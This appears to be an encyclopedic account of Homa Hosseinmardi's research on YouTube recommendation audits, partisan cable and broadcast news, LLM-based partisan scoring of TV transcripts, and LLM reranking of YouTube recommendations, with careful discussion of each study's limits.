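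Researchers still disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit using 360 bots grouped by Hosseinmardi's six categories, reports the opposite. In 2026, her own team wrote in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* that recent audits had found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing, but that the direction of any skew was disputed. Her team is involved in this debate, though its summary fits the evidence from Haroon and Chen.

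All these audits measure what people see, which is only part of radicalisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also measured opinions. Participants chose up to five videos from menus that either favoured the side they had just watched or balanced the two sides, and the slanted menus had little effect on polarization. The experiment covered only a single session, so it cannot rule out slower changes.

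The audits are also getting old. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated audits of TikTok's recommender, one of them more than three years after the original, and found significant changes. Watching a video had replaced following an account as the strongest influence on recommendations. Changing the measure of personalisation could also produce completely different findings. The study covered only TikTok, but YouTube's recommender may also have changed since Hosseinmardi's bots ran in early 2023, so their results may not describe the current one.

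### Public statements and links to Google

"I can't claim that there's no fault for any platform," Hosseinmardi told Ladyzhensky in 2021. She called platforms "reflections of big problems in society" and said of the companies, "They should do their part, but we should do our part as well." In 2022 she gave a counterpoint in an NBC News report on a study that found YouTube had pushed Trump supporters towards videos about voter fraud.

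The Annenberg School for Communication at her university headlined its account of the bot study *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, a broader claim than the research supports. Both papers concern average effects, and the 2021 paper explicitly warns that its findings reveal little about the radicalisation of individuals or small groups.

Hosseinmardi discloses two awards from Google and a talk at YouTube. She gives no date for the $20,000 research award on her CV and no amount for the Google Cloud award on her website.

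Both PNAS papers declare no competing interests, and neither names Google as a funder. The 2021 paper credits Harmony Laboratories, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The 2024 paper credits Carnegie again, along with Richard Jay Mack, the US and Swiss national science foundations and the European Union. Nielsen provided the panel data for both.

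## Television news and language models

Between her two YouTube studies, Hosseinmardi studied television, which most research on echo chambers (audiences that hear mainly one side's views) had left out. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022) compared television with online news using two Nielsen panels from 2016 to 2019. One recorded the viewing of about 85,000 Americans in an average month, and the other the desktop browsing of about 60,000. Hosseinmardi was the second of several authors, after Daniel Muise of Stanford University.

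### One-sided news audiences

The team counted people as "partisan-segregated" in any month when they spent most of their news time on sources from one side. For television, it classified Fox News as right-wing and MSNBC and CNN as left-wing. For online news, it used an existing ranking of websites, classifying those further left than TheGuardian.com as left-wing and those further right than FoxNews.com as right-wing.

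By these rules, about 17% of Americans had one-sided television news diets in an average month, split almost evenly between left and right, compared with about 4% online. If CNN counts as centrist, the left-wing television share falls from 8.7% to 3.6%. The strictest rules, which also require 75% of a person's news time to be one-sided, give totals of about 9% for television and 1% for the web. The television and online figures are not fully comparable because the online rule, taken literally, excludes FoxNews.com, while the television rule includes the Fox News channel.

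Most people did not stay in these audiences for long. Of those who started a one-sided news diet online, 2% on the left and 6% on the right still had it six months later. On television the figures were roughly 20% and 30%. Muise and colleagues concluded that only about 4% of the population is in long-lasting echo chambers on television.

The three most partisan groups of viewers made up 21% of the population but accounted for 64% of all television news minutes. The partisan audience grew while the total television news audience shrank. In Penn Engineering's *Homa Hosseinmardi on TV, Social Media and Political Echo Chambers*, Hosseinmardi described the audience as "distilled."

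She presented the argument to a general audience in an op-ed for The Conversation, *Don’t be too quick to blame social media for America’s polarization* (2022). Its headline added that cable news "has a bigger effect", and Nieman Lab reprinted it as *Cable news has a much bigger effect on America’s polarization* (2022). But the study measured what people watched, not their opinions. The link to polarization came from other research on selective exposure to news. The study is also a weak basis for a comparison with social media, because it recorded the news sites people reached from social media but not the posts they read there, or anything on their phones. The op-ed does include the important caveat that the vast majority of Americans still have fairly balanced news diets, which Techdirt kept in its reprint, *Yet Another Study Finds Cable News Has A Much Bigger Effect* (2022).

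### Cable and broadcast news move apart

One-sided viewing matters less if every channel carries much the same news. To find out whether they do, Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues analysed transcripts of 328,432 episodes from December 2012 to October 2022. Their 2025 paper, *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news*, with Hosseinmardi as first author, covered three cable channels (Fox News, CNN and MSNBC) and the national news on three broadcast networks (ABC, CBS and NBC).

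The team separated the choice of topics from the language used about them. It divided the transcripts into 13.4 million short segments and looked for 24 topics, such as immigration, taxes and abortion. The team used the language model BERT to find likely segments for each topic, had crowd workers check samples, and trained classifiers on the workers' answers. The classifiers had an average precision of 78%.

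ABC, CBS and NBC gave similar amounts of time to each topic throughout the decade, while the cable channels diverged from them. CNN and MSNBC became more alike, and Fox News grew less like either. Fox News gave more attention to immigration, taxes and the economy, which suited Republican politicians, and MSNBC gave more to abortion and ethnicity.

To compare language, the team asked how easily a listener could identify a station from a single word or two-word phrase. For phrase *j* and stations *A* and *B*, the chance that it came from *A* is

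$$\rho_j = \frac{q_j^{A}}{q_j^{A}+q_j^{B}}$$

where *q* is the phrase's share of all phrases on that station. If a phrase made up 3 in 10,000 on one station and 1 in 10,000 on the other, a listener who heard it could be 75% sure that it came from the first. The "polarization" between two stations is the average chance of a correct guess, so 0.5 means that they sound the same. The team compared stations only when they were covering the same topic.

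The cable channels started at about 0.54 on average against the broadcasters and rose by about 0.016. Fox News rose by 0.025. These changes look small because they describe a single phrase. In the research on congressional speeches that introduced the measure, 0.54 for one phrase meant a 73% chance of identifying a speaker's party after a minute of speech. Hard news programmes contributed more than talk shows to the growing gap with the broadcasters, although talk shows still had the most distinctive language.

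The audience for the shared version of the news was also shrinking. The share of US adults who mainly watched broadcast news fell from about 35% in 2016 to about 25% in 2023, while the share who mainly watched cable stayed near 15%. Even so, Hosseinmardi and colleagues made more cautious claims about polarization than those in the op-ed. They wrote that partisan television may make individual viewers more extreme without having caused mass polarization, and that other causes, such as economic inequality and polarization among politicians, may matter more.

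### Scoring television with an LLM

The 2025 measure can show that two stations sound different, but not which is further to the left or right. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, a study led by Upasana Dutta and released in November 2026, added a left-right dimension. Hosseinmardi helped design the research. Dutta ran the analyses and wrote the paper with Clauset and Watts.

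The study covers 408,464 episodes from the same six stations, from January 2013 to March 2025. The team cut the transcripts into segments of about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the segments from 10,000 episodes on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and gave a short reason for each score. Scoring every segment with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the team trained a smaller neural network to imitate it and used that network to score the rest.

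Fox News's monthly median ranged from 68 to 81, MSNBC's from 50 down to 27 and CNN's from 51 down to 31. The broadcasters stayed at about 50, partly because they spent about three quarters of their airtime on crime and on topics outside the main political categories. More than 90% of Fox News episodes were clearly conservative, with scores above 60, while about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's were clearly liberal, with scores below 40.

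MSNBC's average moved 12 points to the left between 2013–2016 and 2017–2020, and CNN's moved 8. Both stations became more moderate after Joe Biden's election. Fox News became more conservative after each presidential election, whichever party won.

The team then read the reasons GPT-4o gave and drew eight features from them. Six cover criticism of Democratic or Republican views, support for either party's views, and blame directed at either party. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. GPT-4o marked each feature as present or absent, and a linear regression on the eight explained 73% of the variance in partisan scores.

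In the regression, a segment with none of the features scores 50.4. Support for Republican views adds 17.1 and criticism of Democratic views adds 8.6, so a segment with both would score about 76. Criticism of Republican views subtracts 8.2 and blame for Republicans subtracts 9.1, so a segment with those two would score about 33.

| Share of segments with the feature | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
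| Support for its own side's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Criticism of the other side's views | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Focus on facts | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

Fox News supported Republican views more often than it criticised Democratic ones, both overall and on every topic except climate change. MSNBC and CNN criticised Republican views more often than they supported Democratic ones, especially while Donald Trump was president. Fox News also combined support and criticism in the same segment more often. The odds that a Fox News segment supported Republican views were 12.6 times as high when it also criticised Democratic ones. The corresponding figure for MSNBC was 4.2.

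### What a partisan score can establish

The scores reproduce human judgement well. Three trained research assistants rated 250 segments, and GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with their average ratings. The model's scores matched those of individual raters about as closely as the raters' scores matched one another. They were just as accurate for programmes broadcast after the model's training data ended, so the accuracy did not simply come from training on what people had written about the programmes. An older method, which learns partisan phrases from speeches in Congress, had a correlation of only 0.23 on the same segments.

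GPT-4o might have a political lean, so the team also had Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1 rescore the 10,000 episodes. Some of these models spread the scores more widely and others gave scores closer to the centre, but the main differences between the stations remained with all four.

These checks make the direction of change fairly secure. Whether Fox News is more partisan than MSNBC is harder to settle, because it depends on where neutral lies. Between 2017 and 2020, Fox News averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, about 25 and 16 points from the midpoint of 50. If neutral were 54.6, they would be equally far from it. The broadcasters' scores near 50 support the chosen midpoint only if the broadcasters are themselves neutral. Agreement between models and people doesn't settle this either, since both could lean the same way, as the team acknowledges.

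The 73% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Support for Republican views is close to what a conservative score means, so the two should go together. The features came from GPT-4o's explanations, and the same model produced both the predictors and the outcome in the regression. When the team repeated the analysis with human labels, all six party features kept their direction and statistical significance, so the pattern isn't just a quirk of the model. Inflammatory language may still matter even though it had almost no effect on the score, because the left and right both use it and its effects on a left-right scale can cancel out.

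A partisan score does not measure accuracy. GPT-4o rated the wording of each transcript without checking whether it was true, and it did not process the footage. A run of critical stories about a president might reflect the station's bias or the president's conduct. This ambiguity affects the results for MSNBC and CNN, whose leftward shift coincided with Trump's first term. The data don't cover viewers, so they can't show whether the coverage changed what people believed.

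### Reordering YouTube's recommendations

The television study used an LLM only to label content, while *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, released in June 2026, used LLMs to choose which videos to put first. Ghasemian is the first author and Hosseinmardi the second, followed by Dutta and Watts. The paper does not state what each of them contributed.

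The recommendations came from the bots in the 2024 YouTube study. The team built 9,848 viewing sessions from the histories of 97 people, keeping only sessions with a good deal of political or social content. Each session contained ten consecutive videos and the 30 sidebar recommendations that YouTube offered after the tenth. The team gave an LLM short summaries of all 40 videos and had it rerank the 30 recommendations. They tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI, and the open-weight Qwen3.8.

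Each model received two prompts. The plain prompt was a request for the videos that best matched the person's recent viewing. The second added the social constraints of including legitimate views from across the political spectrum and ranking conspiratorial or extremist videos lower.

The main outcome was how high such "problematic" videos ranked, measured by AUC, which the link-prediction study also used. Here AUC is the probability that a problematic video ranks above a harmless one. Suppose a list has five videos, with the problematic ones at ranks 1 and 4. The two problematic and three harmless videos make six pairs. The video at rank 1 is above all three harmless ones, and the video at rank 4 is above only the one at rank 5. The problematic video ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A random order would again score 0.5 on average, but here a lower score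 is better.

The main results come from the 5,965 right-leaning sessions. In the table, "same lean" is the chance that a right-leaning video ranks above one that isn't right-leaning. "Similarity" is the chance that the candidate most similar to the video the person watched next ranks above another candidate.

| Who ordered the list | Problematic | Same lean | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
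| Plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Plain prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Social constraints, GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Social constraints, Qwen3.8 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Social constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

With the plain prompt, two of the three models moved problematic videos up the list without being asked to, probably because they matched the history too closely. A simpler program that ranked videos by text similarity, without an LLM, did slightly worse than those two, at 0.68. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not move problematic videos up. In a separate test, it also refused 590 of 600 requests to favour the user's political side, so its built-in safeguards may explain the difference, but the team couldn't confirm this.

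The constraints pushed problematic videos down with every model. They also pushed right-leaning videos below the rest, as shown by "same lean" scores below 0.5. This happened partly because the prompt asked for a range of views and partly because most of the problematic videos in these data were right-leaning. Still, a platform that used this prompt would demote right-leaning videos for right-leaning viewers, many of whom would object. It might not give them more variety either, because the top ten videos were not more politically diverse than YouTube's by a statistically significant margin.

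Compared with the plain prompt, the constraints lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.09 and a measure of matching topics by 0.03 to 0.06. Ghasemian and his co-authors stress that the constrained lists still did at least as well as YouTube's on both. That is easy to achieve, because YouTube doesn't rank by similarity. In the 106 sessions where the 30 candidates included the video the person actually watched next, YouTube's AUC for that video was 0.70 and the constrained prompt's was 0.59. The sample is small, the margins of error overlap, and YouTube's own promotion may have led people to the video. But the result leaves open whether users would find the constrained list as good as their current one.

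The team also tested whether the models match topic or politics when the two conflict. It made up histories about one topic from one political extreme. The candidate videos were either on the same topic from the opposite side or on other topics from the same side. For abortion and immigration, the models favoured videos on the same topic. For elections, which overlap with many other topics, they mostly favoured videos from the same side. When every candidate was on the same topic, the models promoted videos that shared the history's politics.

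No live users saw any of these lists, so the study can't show what people would have clicked on or how the new order would have affected them. Left-leaning sessions made up only 17% of the total, and those furthest to the left came from nine people. GPT-4o-mini labeled which videos were problematic. It found 88% of those that human raters identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. Random labeling errors would make the differences between methods look smaller than they are. But if the model tended to mislabel strongly partisan videos as extremist, part of the apparent improvement would come from removing partisan videos.

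### Public views on AI

Hosseinmardi's published work on AI risk is mainly about what people see and how it might influence them. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* argues that the wording of a recommender's prompt is a choice about values, not a neutral default. Hosseinmardi and her co-authors want platforms to stress-test LLM recommenders for social harms, as developers already test chatbots for misuse. They attribute the danger to using LLMs without safeguards and don't oppose LLM recommenders themselves.

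Her work on LLM safety and persuasion at UCLA continues this line of research. She is also preparing a study of news-like content on YouTube with Ghasemian, Dutta, Rothschild, Watts and Jennifer Allen. She appears to have made no public statement about humans losing control of advanced AI or about how to align it with human goals.
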